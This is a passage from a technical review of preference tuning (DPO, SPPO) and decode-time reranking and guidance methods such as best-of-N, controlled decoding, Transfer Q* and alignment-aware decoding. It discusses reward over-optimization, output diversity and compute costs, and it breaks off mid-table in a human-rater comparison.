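Reranking still helped, and Wu and colleagues infer from this that SPPO had not over-optimized PairRM. The inference has some merit, because reranking by PairRM improves the judge's average score only if PairRM's preferences among the model's own samples agree with the judge's more often than not. A model that had learned to exploit PairRM's errors might not meet this condition, because the samples PairRM ranked highest would be the ones that exploited those errors most. The judge is a separate and much larger model from the GPT-4 family, so it should catch many of PairRM's mistakes.

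But reranking only compares samples from the same model. If training has made all 16 answers too long, too confident or worse at arithmetic, PairRM can still pick the best of them and the win rate will still rise. A gain from reranking therefore shows that PairRM remains useful for choosing among the model's current answers, but not that training on PairRM improved those answers. The judge may also share some of PairRM's preferences, as it did with length, and a language model that compares two fluent answers can miss a factual error.

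In the same study, PairRM, the proxy reward, ranked each new round of DPO above the one before, but the models got worse at mathematics, an ability that users care about. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, the original Mistral model scored 41.9%, and the DPO models scored 40.3%, 40.0% and 32.3% after one, two and three rounds. Snorkel's model scored 36.8%. SPPO did much better, with 42.7% after its third round.

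PairRM also rated the third-round IPO model above the third-round SPPO model, although the IPO model's length-controlled win rate was lower (20.1% against 28.5%). The claim that PairRM was not over-optimized is therefore fairly plausible for SPPO on Mistral but doubtful for DPO and IPO. Wu and colleagues don't report reranking for the DPO models they trained, where the signs of over-optimization were clearest.

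Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *S-SPPO* that PairRM often predicts a near-certain win for one of two responses that mean almost the same thing. SPPO then trains the model to reproduce that confidence. They also tracked SPPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct over three rounds. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.7% to 38.8%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 and the MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.93 out of 10.

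Chen, Zhu and colleagues call the Arena-Hard result a "severe performance collapse", which is hard to justify for 1.2 points on 500 queries. Still, the pattern suggests that the gains on AlpacaEval overstated the general improvement. In the same study, switching to a different judge from the GPT-4 family raised the third-round Mistral SPPO model's score from 28.5% to 34.9%, but the original Mistral model's only from 17.1% to 18.8%. The choice of judge changed the measured benefit of SPPO by about 4.6 points, more than the 3.6 to 4.3 points that reranking added to the tuned models on the same measure.

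### Samples, spread and temperature

How much best-of-N gains depends on how many samples it draws and how much their quality varies. If the rewards of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_r, the best of N samples beats the average by m_N · σ_r, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws:

| N | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
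| **m_N** | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.59 |

The first four samples provide more than half the benefit of 16. Going from 16 to 64 adds 0.58 standard deviations but takes four times the compute.

That is the gain in proxy reward. If the proxy and gold rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected gain in gold reward is

ρ · m_N · (standard deviation of the gold reward)

so a scorer with ρ = 0.33 delivers a third of what a perfect one would. This is a realistic value for PairRM. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, drew 128 responses per prompt from a Mistral 7B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. On instructions from the AlpacaFarm data set, the rank correlation between PairRM and the gold model was 0.33.

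Under the normal approximation, PairRM's pick from 128 samples should then beat a randomly chosen response about 73% of the time, which matches what Ichihara and colleagues measured. A 7-billion-parameter reward model with a correlation (ρ) of 0.62 reached 97%, above the 89% the approximation gives. Replacing a weak scorer can therefore help more than drawing extra samples. Best-of-4 with ρ = 0.62 gains 0.64 standard deviations of gold reward, while best-of-16 with ρ = 0.33 gains 0.58.

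The approximation relies on the correlation holding up to the highest proxy scores, and it may not hold there. Ichihara and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples when the preference labels contained 25% noise, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree.

The spread of the rewards matters as much as the correlation. The expected reward of an exponentially reweighted model grows at a rate equal to the reward's variance, and the gain from best-of-N is similarly proportional to the standard deviation. If DPO halves that standard deviation, the gain from best-of-16 falls from 1.77 to 0.88 of the original standard deviations, which is less than best-of-4 gained before. Recovering the old gain would take about 3,000 samples.

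Raising the sampling temperature restores some variety by making unlikely tokens appear more often, but the average response usually gets worse. Whether this helps overall depends on N. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the average reward by 0.5 and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.4. The extra spread adds only 0.23 to the expected reward of best-of-2, but it adds 0.71 for best-of-16, more than making up for the loss. A temperature chosen for single answers is therefore likely to be too low for best-of-16, unless quality drops steeply as the temperature rises.

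### How DPO narrows a model's outputs

DPO tends to make a model's responses more alike. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compared dialogue responses from a 2023 model with 2.8 billion parameters before and after DPO. Entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, fell from 3.51 to 2.80, and a score for the overlap between sampled responses rose from 0.096 to 0.145. The win rate against the data set's preferred responses rose from 33.5% to 48.5%. The paper's modified loss achieved both a higher win rate (57.0%) and higher entropy (3.01) than DPO, so better answers don't have to reduce variety as much as DPO does.

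*Antislop* (2025) used DPO to stop models from overusing stock phrases. Vocabulary became less varied as the list of banned phrases grew. For a 12-billion-parameter model, lexical diversity fell to 91% of its original level with 2,000 banned patterns and to 74% with 8,000.

The most detailed measurements are in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026). They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a checkpoint after every stage of training. The family includes Instruct models, which answer directly, and Think models, which reason at length first. For 15 tasks, they drew 16 responses per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter versions and measured how much the responses differed in meaning.

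| | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|
| **Before post-training** | 100% | 100% |
| **Change from supervised fine-tuning** | −38 | −62 |
| **Change from DPO** | −23 | −4 |
| **Change from reinforcement learning** | −5 | +4 |
| **Remaining** | 34% | 38% |

How much diversity DPO removes depends heavily on the training before it. In the Instruct models, DPO removed 37% of the diversity left after supervised fine-tuning. In the Think models, it removed only about 10%, because fine-tuning on reasoning traces from just two teacher models had already removed most of the diversity. On GSM8K, DPO made the Instruct model's answers slightly more diverse.

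Across tasks, 16 responses from the untuned model amounted to about 3.4 answers with distinct meanings, and 16 from the final models to about 1.8. Vocabulary stayed as varied or became more so, so samples from a tuned model can differ in wording while making the same points.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Losing them is an improvement, but it leaves a reranker fewer mistakes to correct. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues report that every Olmo model they tested found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 94–97% of problems. A single attempt succeeded 56% of the time for the untuned model and 93% for the final Think model. A perfect selector choosing among the 16 attempts could therefore add around 40 points to the first and at most 4 to the second. DPO accounts for only part of that difference, since the Think model went through all three training stages.

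*Sequent-Prover* (2026) tests the effect of DPO separately, on logic problems whose solutions a program can check. A 4-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning and the same model after DPO both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. After DPO, the model solved 25 problems it had never solved before and failed on 8 it had. In the 27-billion-parameter version, DPO mainly made success more consistent from one attempt to the next. With a perfect checker and enough attempts, the models before and after DPO would score almost the same, so the gains from DPO and selection would overlap almost completely. Open-ended questions leave more room for both DPO and selection to help, because no program can pick out the best essay and one good answer can still be better than another.

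Higher temperatures may not make up for the variety lost in tuning. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), 97% of the answers in a typical set of samples from a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model fell into a single cluster, compared with 38% for the same model before tuning. Raising the temperature to 1.5 restored some variety and made voting among the samples more useful, but the loss of quality was almost five times as large as the gain from voting. The study doesn't separate DPO from other kinds of tuning. Voting is also a harsher test than reranking because it favors the most common answer, while a good reward model can pick out a single excellent one.

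None of these studies measured how DPO changes the spread of rewards, which determines the gain from best-of-N. Differences in meaning don't determine that spread, because responses with the same meaning can differ in clarity and responses with different meanings can be equally good. The 2025 and 2026 measurements also didn't use a reward model to choose among samples before and after DPO, so for newer models they show a plausible cause of overlap but not its size. Because PairRM is overconfident about near-identical answers, a narrowed model's proxy scores can remain widely spread when the real differences in quality have almost disappeared. Reranking would then keep raising the proxy reward by choosing between answers that a reader could hardly tell apart.

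## Guiding a tuned model during generation with a value function

Best-of-N completes every candidate, even those that start badly. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2024) instead uses a prefix scorer to guide the model as it generates text, and includes a test on a DPO model.

### Controlled decoding step by step

The value of an unfinished response is the average final reward if the reference model writes the rest:

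V(x, text so far) = average of r(x, y) over the reference model's completions

If an opening leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its value is 0.5. Trading value against KL divergence at each token gives a solution of the same exponential form as DPO's:

π(token) ∝ π_ref(token) · exp(λ · V(x, text so far + token))

Here λ sets the strength of the guidance.

There are too many possible completions to average over, so a prefix scorer has to learn the values. An older method, FUDGE, samples responses from the reference model and labels every prefix with the final reward of its response. These labels are correct on average but noisy, because a good prefix sometimes leads to a low-reward response.

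Mudgal and colleagues' own version, CD-Q, uses the fact that a prefix's value equals the average value of all the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the reference model's next-token probabilities. For each prefix in the training data, CD-Q takes this weighted average of the scorer's current outputs for every possible next token, then moves the prefix's score toward it using a squared loss. At the end of a response, the target is the actual reward, and repeated updates carry the reward back to earlier tokens. The training responses can come from any source, but CD-Q needs the reference model's probabilities to compute the targets.

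The decoder can apply the prefix scorer at each token, sampling from the formula above. Alternatively, it can draw K continuations of M tokens each, keep the one with the highest prefix score, and repeat until the response ends. If M is large enough to cover the whole response, this becomes best-of-K using the prefix scorer to rank the responses.

In Mudgal and colleagues' tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, which used a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, choosing among blocks of tokens substantially improved on the training-based methods, while token-by-token guidance hardly did. Blocks shorter than 32 tokens generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. Even the best version did not match best-of-K with the full reward model. The scorer's lower accuracy may explain part of this gap. It picked the human-preferred response in 63.1% of complete test pairs, compared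 with 70.9% for the reward model used to train it.

Block selection needs far fewer samples than best-of-K because it makes several choices per response. When the reward was response length, block selection with K = 6 gave about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. The upper bound on the KL divergence, log K − (K − 1)/K, applies to each block separately, so the total bound for three blocks at K = 6 is 2.88, close to the 2.93 for best-of-50.

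### A DPO model with a scorer from the untuned model

In Experiment 7, Mudgal and colleagues used CD-Q to guide a DPO model without retraining the prefix scorer, which had been exposed only to the untuned model's probabilities. They had trained the DPO model "online", repeatedly sampling two responses from the current model and using a reward model to choose the better one. The prefix scorer had learned from the same reward model. A larger PaLM 2 model then compared the responses with those of the untuned model.

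At equal KL divergence from the untuned model, combining DPO with guided decoding did about as well as guided decoding alone, and narrowly better at larger divergences. The main difference was that the combination needed fewer samples. To reach a total KL divergence of about 5, the DPO model needed K = 8 and the untuned model needed K = 32. The experimenters attributed 2.5 of the 5 to DPO training and the other 2.5 to guided decoding.

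This accounting largely determines the values of K in advance. Mudgal and colleagues chose K so that the decoding stage's KL divergence, estimated from the upper bound, would roughly match DPO's. Their figures fit responses of about two blocks, for which the bound is 2.4 at K = 8 and 5.0 at K = 32. If DPO uses half of a KL budget of 5, the formula leaves room for about K = 8, regardless of answer quality. In the experiments, the two systems had similar win rates at that point.

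The total of 5 is also uncertain because the bound can overstate the decoding stage's divergence, and adding the two stages' divergences can understate the true total.

Suppose DPO had taught the model to write exactly as if it were choosing the best of 8 blocks. Choosing the best of 8 blocks from that model would then be equivalent to choosing the best of 64 from the untuned one. For two blocks, adding the drift from the two stages gives 4.8, but the formula for K = 64 gives 6.3. The guided tuned model may therefore have drifted further than the guided untuned model the experiment compared it with.

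At a win rate of about 70%, the DPO model needed as few as 4 candidates per block, while the untuned model needed 32, so the saving in samples does not depend on the KL estimate. Longer responses may explain some of that win rate. In another experiment, guiding the untuned model toward helpfulness and harmlessness made its responses longer, and the win rate fell when Mudgal and colleagues added a penalty to keep the length constant.

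The results fit the theory for one reward used twice, in which a second stage has the same effect as stronger training. They are good evidence that DPO reduces the compute that guided decoding needs, but only weak evidence that it improves the best achievable answers. Experiment 7 contains all four systems needed to test additivity, since the untuned model's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. However, Mudgal and colleagues compare the systems at equal KL divergence, and a test of additivity would have to compare the gains from guidance at the same K.

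### How much computation tuning saves

With K = 32, the model generates 32 tokens for every token the user receives. Reducing K to 8 cuts the number of generated tokens by 75%, and reducing it to 4 cuts it by 87.5%. Calls to the prefix scorer fall in the same proportion. If the candidates run in parallel, however, the user may not notice much difference in speed.

DPO training takes a fixed amount of compute, so it saves compute overall only if the model is used enough. Suppose training takes as much compute as generating 2.4 billion tokens. Reducing K from 32 to 8 saves 24 generated tokens per answer token, so the savings match the training compute after 100 million answer tokens. A popular service would soon reach that figure, but a research group testing many reward models might never reach it.

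Experiment 8 compared decoders at equal K. At K = 4, the guided DPO model and the DPO model with best-of-4 performed equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness. Guiding with the value function still has a practical advantage, because the decoder can show the user each block as soon as it chooses it, while best-of-4 has to wait for complete responses. For a 320-token answer in blocks of 32, the first words can appear after a tenth of the generation time.

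The other half of Experiment 8 used length as the reward and came out differently. Guiding the untuned model beat DPO with best-of-K at K = 4, 8 and 16, and the gap widened as K grew. Mudgal and colleagues take this as a sign that guided decoding is strictly better than DPO at the same throughput. That conclusion seems too broad, because length is unusually easy to pursue block by block, since any continuation that doesn't end the response helps. They also did not guide the DPO model in this test, so it leaves open whether combining DPO with guidance would have worked best for length.

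### When the value function belongs to another model

A prefix scorer trained on the reference model predicts how the reference model would finish a response, but after DPO, the DPO model finishes it instead. Suppose a question allows a short, safe answer with a reward of 1, or a derivation that earns 2 if correct and 0 if not. The reference model completes the derivation correctly 30% of the time and the DPO model 80%.

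| Opening | Value under the reference model | Value under the DPO model |
|---|---|---|
| **Short answer** | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Derivation** | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Even a perfect scorer for the reference model would steer the DPO model to the short answer and lower the expected reward by 0.6. In practice, the scorer may also be inaccurate on the DPO model's text if that text differs from the scorer's training data.

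Guided decoding creates a milder version of this problem even without DPO, because the value function assumes that guidance will stop after the current token. Consider one opening that always leads to a reward of 1, and another that leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have a value of 1, but the second is better for a decoder that can steer toward the 2 later. To sample from the exact optimum for complete responses, the decoder would have to replace the plain average with

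(1/λ) · log[average of exp(λ · r)]

which at λ = 1 gives 1.00 for the first opening and 1.43 for the second.

Experiment 7 suggests that a moderate mismatch is tolerable, at least for a DPO model with a KL divergence of about 2.5. Mudgal and colleagues also transferred their scorers to two other untuned PaLM 2 models, where guided decoding performed about as well as best-of-K. This may be because tone and refusals, which matter a lot for helpfulness and harmlessness, show up early in a response whichever model writes the rest. Mudgal and colleagues didn't retrain the scorer on the DPO model, so it is unknown how much the mismatch hurts performance.

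Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* that this mismatch limits value functions trained only on the base model's samples, so they train in rounds. They sample four responses per prompt, score them with a reward model and fit the value function. The guided model then generates better responses for the next round. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the guided model's dialogue responses to those of its supervised fine-tuned base 77.52% of the time.

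That figure comes from a base model with no preference tuning, so it does not measure the effect of adding guidance to a preference-tuned model. Liu and colleagues also guided publicly available instruction-tuned models, and their method achieved higher rewards than the other decoders tested. This is closer to guiding a DPO model, although instruction tuning does not always include DPO. Applying the method to a DPO model would only require drawing the first round of samples from that model.

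Another option is to make the score independent of the model that finishes the response. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) trains a reward model to give each fragment the score of its best possible completion. This method takes the maximum over the next tokens, whereas CD-Q takes the average. The derivation in the example would score 2 whichever model finishes it, even though it is the right choice only for the DPO model. A score based on the best completion can therefore be too high when the model is unlikely to write that completion.

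### Transfer Q*: letting the DPO model finish the response

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, estimate the value function with the tuned model's own completions. At each step, the decoder samples 10 candidate tokens from the DPO model, lets that model complete the response after each one, and scores the results with the target reward. It then samples the next token with probability proportional to

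π_DPO(token) · exp(estimated value / α)

In the direct form of the method, the target reward is the one the DPO model was trained on, so the model generating the completions is already tuned for that reward.

The indirect form is for a DPO model trained on some other reward, r_old. Its completions no longer represent the model that the developer wants, so the decoder has to reweight them. From the solution of the RLHF objective, the ideal model for the new reward r is

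π_new ∝ π_DPO · exp((r − r_old)/β)

and each completion's reward is therefore multiplied by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. Completions count for more if the new reward rates them higher than the old one did. The weights can become extreme when β is small. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 between the rewards changes the weight by a factor of about 150, so an estimate from a few completions may be very noisy.

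The experiments test reward-guided decoding on top of tuning, because the decoder starts from the tuned model's probabilities and adds a reward. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts in each of three direct set-ups. The table gives the share of comparisons that Transfer Q* won or tied.

| Opponent | Zephyr-7B-α | Pythia-6.9B | Starling-7B-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuned model alone** | 70.67% | 77.34% | 70.00% |
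| **Tuned model with ARGS** | 68.00% | 71.33% | 74.00% |
| **SFT model with ARGS** | 86.67% | 72.00% | 75.34% |
| **Approximate controlled decoding** | 66.67% | 65.34% | 67.34% |

Counting ties as successes inflates these figures, but the gain over the tuned models is probably real. Transfer Q* lost to them in only 29%, 23% and 30% of comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless ties exceeded about 41%, 55% and 40% of the results, respectively. The last row is weak evidence about Mudgal and colleagues' method, because the code was unavailable and the substitute had no trained prefix scorer.

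The average rewards are harder to interpret. Chakraborty and colleagues rescaled them so that the SFT model always scores 0 and Transfer Q* scores 1, which preserves the ranking but hides the size of the gains. The decoder was also maximizing the same reward used to score it.

Transfer Q* also requires a lot of computation if the decoder follows the algorithm literally. For a 200-token answer, completing the response after each of 10 candidate tokens at every step takes about 200,000 generated tokens, compared with 3,200 for best-of-16. The guided model can also drift further from the SFT model as answers get longer. For rewards between 0 and 1 and an answer of T tokens, Chakraborty and colleagues bound the KL divergence from the SFT model by 1/β + T/α. With β = 0.1, their setting of α = 1, and 200 tokens, DPO contributes 10 to this bound and decoding contributes 200. The actual divergence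 may be far smaller, but the bound gives little assurance that the guided model stays near the SFT model.

### Scoring fragments with an ordinary reward model

Many decoders, such as ARGS, score partial responses with an ordinary reward model instead of a value function. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu et al., 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give partial ones any score, because the training loss doesn't include them. For instance, such a model could score every partial response 0 and every complete response correctly. Guidance would then have no effect until the final token.

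Reward models generalize from complete responses to partial ones, but they can still score a fragment as if it were a finished answer. For example, a reward model may give "There are two cases to consider" a low score because it is a poor answer, even though it may be an excellent opening. Khanov and colleagues suspected a related problem when their average reward fell at high reward weights. They thought strong guidance may favor tokens that score well immediately but lead to a worse response.

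Rashid and colleagues instead train the reward model on prefixes, cutting both responses in a preference pair to the same length and keeping the original label. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores determines the probability that a response starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second. This probability depends on how responses in the data set continue, so the scores can still be wrong for a DPO model that continues differently. In their tests, the method beat ARGS and controlled decoding and performed about as well as DPO, but they did not use it to guide a DPO model.

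A reward model's accuracy on a partial response also depends on where the response is cut. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARDS, a decoder that ends a segment when the language model becomes uncertain about the next token, which often happens where a new idea begins. An ordinary reward model was almost as accurate on these segments as on complete responses, and its scores correlated better with the final reward than they did on fixed-length segments. CARDS accepts a segment if its reward exceeds a threshold that rises during the response. Otherwise, it usually samples a new one.

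CARDS needs far fewer reward-model calls than ARGS and generates less discarded text than best-of-N. Li and colleagues measured the cost with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Language-model calls per response | Reward-model calls per response | Minutes per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-20** | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| **ARGS** | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| **CARDS** | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

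A DPO model would probably need a different uncertainty threshold. DPO tends to make the next token more predictable, so a threshold chosen for the reference model would produce fewer, longer segments.

Li and colleagues also compared their method, CARDS, with DPO rather than adding it to a DPO-trained model. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, CARDS raised the average reward from 5.05 to 12.49, while DPO raised it to 5.23. GPT-4's ratings differed much less, at 7.05 for the untuned model, 7.25 for DPO and 7.65 for CARDS. The same reward model guided CARDS and scored the outputs, so the reward scores greatly exaggerate the advantage of CARDS over DPO.

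### Newer guides compared with DPO

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares several guided decoders with DPO. The main experiments start from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-4o judges responses to 300 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, ARGS scored 26.24% against DPO, Transfer Q* 33.37% and CARDS 41.55%. GenARM, which uses a reward model trained to score individual tokens, scored 52.25%, and the paper's own method, also called LLMdoctor, scored 61.00%.

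Transfer Q* won or tied only 35% of these comparisons, about half its rate in Chakraborty and colleagues' study. Part of the gap may come from the starting model, which had already had preference tuning in the earlier study but not in this one. The judge and the models also differed. If the starting model explains most of the gap, Transfer Q* works better as an addition to DPO than as a replacement for it.

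LLMdoctor obtains its token rewards by prompting one model to be helpful and then unhelpful. The tokens whose probability changes most between the two prompts receive a positive reward if they appear in a preferred response and a negative one if they appear in a rejected response. A smaller "doctor" model learns from these rewards. During generation, the decoder multiplies the doctor model's next-token probabilities by the large model's, with an adjustable exponent on each.

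A 70-billion-parameter SFT model guided by a 7-billion-parameter doctor model had a length-controlled win rate of 82.5% against a small fixed opponent, compared with 82.0% for a DPO version of the large model. The difference is well within the usual margin of error, so the two methods effectively tied. Shen and colleagues did not guide the DPO version, and the doctor might add little to it, since the doctor and the DPO version both learn from human preference data.

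A small guide could also limit a strong DPO model. Shen and colleagues argue that when a small reward model spreads one response-level score over all the tokens, the large model it guides comes to imitate it and loses its own advantages. They designed LLMdoctor's token rewards to avoid this. With other guides, a developer would have to keep the guidance weak enough for the DPO model's own probabilities to outweigh the guide's scores wherever those probabilities are more reliable.

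## Decoding with the tuned model's own implicit reward

All the decoders described so far need a reward model or a value function when the model answers. A developer who still has the reference model can do without either, because the DPO model and the reference model together already score every token. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token:

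β log[π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = sum over tokens of β log[π_DPO(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far)]

A token's score is positive if DPO training made it more likely at that point in the text, and negative if training made it less likely.

### What the token scores measure

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what these scores mean when DPO training has reached its optimum. Define the value of an unfinished response as

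V(text so far) = β log[average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions]

The optimal model's probability for an opening is the reference model's probability times that average, divided by Z(x). Writing this down for an opening with and without one more token, and dividing, gives

β log[π_opt(token) / π_ref(token)] = V(text so far + token) − V(text so far)

So a token's score is the amount it adds to the value V. Exact token-by-token guidance requires this same V, so ideal log-ratios avoid the error that comes from training a prefix scorer on plain averages.

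DPO trains only on labels for whole responses, so a real model may not assign credit to the right tokens. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and planted two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one. The token scores of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model changed at the two errors and little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't measure how reliably the model assigns credit.

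### What a DPO model inherits from its reference model

Why use the log-ratio at all, when the DPO model has already learned from it? Because even an ideal DPO model doesn't rank responses by reward. For any two responses A and B, the formula for the optimal model gives

log[π_opt(A) / π_opt(B)] = log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* points out that the optimal model therefore still favors B if the reference model favors B strongly enough, even though A has the higher reward. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.05 and B a probability of 0.70, and their rewards are 2 and 0. At β = 1, training multiplies A's odds relative to B by e², or about 7.4, so B is still about 1.9 times as likely as A, down from 14 times.

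A smaller β gives the reward more weight but doesn't remove the problem, because small differences in token probability compound over a long response. At β = 0.1, the worse of two 200-token responses cancels the other's lead of 1 in reward if its tokens are on average only about 5% likelier under the reference model.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* calls this an inherited bias, which is fair if the only goal is to maximize the reward. But the KL penalty is meant to keep the tuned model close to the reference model, whose probabilities reflect grammar, fluency and a good deal of factual knowledge. A reward learned from a few thousand comparisons may be unreliable on these, and a decoder that ignores the reference model completely has nothing else to correct the reward's errors.

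Searching for the DPO model's most probable response doesn't remove the bias either. Rafailov and colleagues show that this search maximizes the reward plus β log π_ref, so the reference model still influences the result. In their 2024 summarization tests, beam search with five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over ordinary decoding, but with more beams the summaries became extremely long and win rates fell. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* found little or no benefit from wider beams on its own DPO models.

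### Alignment-aware decoding and emulated fine-tuning

The method in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, is also called AAD. It builds the response one token at a time:

1. Run the DPO model and the reference model on the text so far.
2. Find the DPO model's most probable next token, and discard every token with less than α = 0.1 times that probability.
3. Among the remaining tokens, choose the one with the largest π_DPO / π_ref.
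4. Repeat until the chosen token ends the response.

The filter in step 2 is essential. If the reference model gives a token a tiny probability, a tiny absolute increase can produce a very large ratio, and DPO training rarely includes enough data to get such tokens right. Ordinary function words have the opposite problem, with ratios that stay near 1 because both models already give them high probability.

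One of the paper's examples is the question "What breed dog is smallest?" After "The smallest", greedy decoding of the DPO model continues with "breed", and AAD continues with "recognized breed". The invented probabilities below show how this can happen.

| Next token | DPO model | Reference model | Ratio | Passes the filter? | EFT, exponent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **breed** | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.86 | Yes | 4% |
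| **dog** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 | Yes | 2% |
| **recognized** | 0.12 | 0.04 | 3.0 | Yes | 31% |
| **officially** | 0.03 | 0.005 | 6.0 | No (below 0.06) | 63% |

At α = 1, only the DPO model's most probable token passes the filter, and AAD becomes ordinary greedy decoding. As α approaches 0, the filter disappears and the text tends to degenerate. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the oracle's scores peaked at α between about 0.1 and 0.2.

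The last column covers emulated fine-tuning (EFT), an older method. To approximate tuning a large model without actually tuning it, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, multiplied the untuned model's token probabilities by the ratio of a small tuned model's probabilities to those of its untuned version. With Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models, this captured nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one.

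If all the models are the same size, the product is the tuned model, and EFT does nothing. EFT becomes a second stage when the ratio is raised to a power λ above 1, which gives DeRa's formula. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses this version as a baseline with λ = 4, so the baseline roughly imitates a DPO model trained with a quarter of the penalty. As λ grows without limit, the formula always picks the token with the largest ratio. AAD is therefore EFT at this limit, with a filter that makes it usable.

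AAD and EFT both need two forward passes per token, one through each model. On a single GPU, this makes them roughly half as fast as greedy decoding. With each model on its own GPU, AAD runs at about 75% of greedy decoding's speed. AAD also needs the DPO model's own SFT checkpoint as the reference model, so it cannot be used when that checkpoint is unavailable. Replacing the checkpoint with small Llama Instruct models unrelated to the DPO training lowered the score on the Skywork data set from 19.27 to 13.08 or lower, below the 13.64 of greedy decoding.

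### Measured gains

Most of the experiments simulate a developer who has few preference labels. DPO and the "picker" reward model for best-of-2 use 10% of the training data, and the "oracle" that scores the answers uses all of it. For two of the six data sets, Skywork and Nectar, the oracle is a published reward model and the prompts come from AlpacaEval. A separate test uses OLMo-2-7B-DPO, an open model trained on a large mixture of preferences, and scores it with the OLMo-2 reward model. The reward scales differ, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

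| | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | Skywork, Llama 3B | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | Skywork, Qwen 4B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference model, greedy** | 0.58 | 7.93 | −4.41 | 9.34 | 1.51 |
| **DPO model, greedy** | 0.68 | 8.45 | −3.73 | 9.54 | 3.27 |
| **DPO model, best-of-2** | 0.85 | 9.04 | −5.18 | 9.35 | 3.44 |
| **DPO model, EFT** | 1.04 | 10.03 | −1.88 | 10.35 | 3.50 |
| **DPO model, AAD** | 2.21 | 13.71 | −0.01 | 14.44 | 3.84 |

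AAD has the highest score in every column. The results measure only the gain from adding decoding to a model already trained with DPO. This setup can't test whether the gains from DPO and decoding are additive, because the reference model on its own has no log-ratio to decode with.

On UltraFeedback, DPO raised the score by 0.10 and AAD then added 1.53. This difference reflects the limited DPO training at least as much as it reflects AAD. The experimenters used a small sample of the data and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, so DPO barely changed the model. On OLMo-2-7B, DPO raised the score by 1.76 and AAD added 0.57. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the gains were 1.85 and 0.35. The OLMo results are the better guide for anyone starting from a thoroughly trained DPO model.

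The appendix contains a more direct comparison, which repeats the 3B Llama tests but lets DPO update all the weights. Greedy decoding of the DPO model improved on all six data sets, and AAD's gain over greedy decoding fell by about half or more on each, from 1.53 to 0.55 on UltraFeedback and from 5.26 to 1.90 on Skywork. On five of the six, the final AAD score was lower than with LoRA. Across these models and a 1B version, AAD lost to EFT in three of twelve cases and to best-of-2 in one. The paper's explanation is that full training leaves less of the preference signal for the decoder to exploit, which is consistent with overlap between the two stages.

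More preference data doesn't have the same effect, however. With full training on Skywork, AAD's average score was slightly below best-of-2's when DPO used 1% of the data (−2.59 against −2.11), but 8.92 points above it when DPO used all the data. Following the log-ratio is only worthwhile once it is accurate, which requires enough preference data.

Oracle scores also sometimes overstate AAD's advantage. With the smallest Qwen model on Nectar, the oracle scored AAD's answer above the greedy DPO answer 84% of the time. When GPT-4 compared the same two methods on AlpacaEval, AAD won only 44% of the time. AAD did better with OLMo-2-7B, where GPT-4 Turbo preferred it to greedy DPO in 71.5% of comparisons, to best-of-2 in 64.6% and to EFT in 58.1%, all outside the margin of error for 805 prompts.

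The paper doesn't correct its win rates for length, and some of its examples suggest that length affects them. In one example, the task is to assign a thermostat to one of four shop departments. Greedy decoding outputs "Smart Home", while AAD outputs a full sentence explaining the choice. A judge may well prefer the explanation, though a user who wanted a label might not.

### Human raters and the best-of-2 baseline

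The human study used the 3B Llama model trained on Skywork. Forty raters made 502 pairwise judgments.

| Opponent | Raters preferring AAD | Opponent's Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| **DPO model, greedy** | 58.7% | 1524 |
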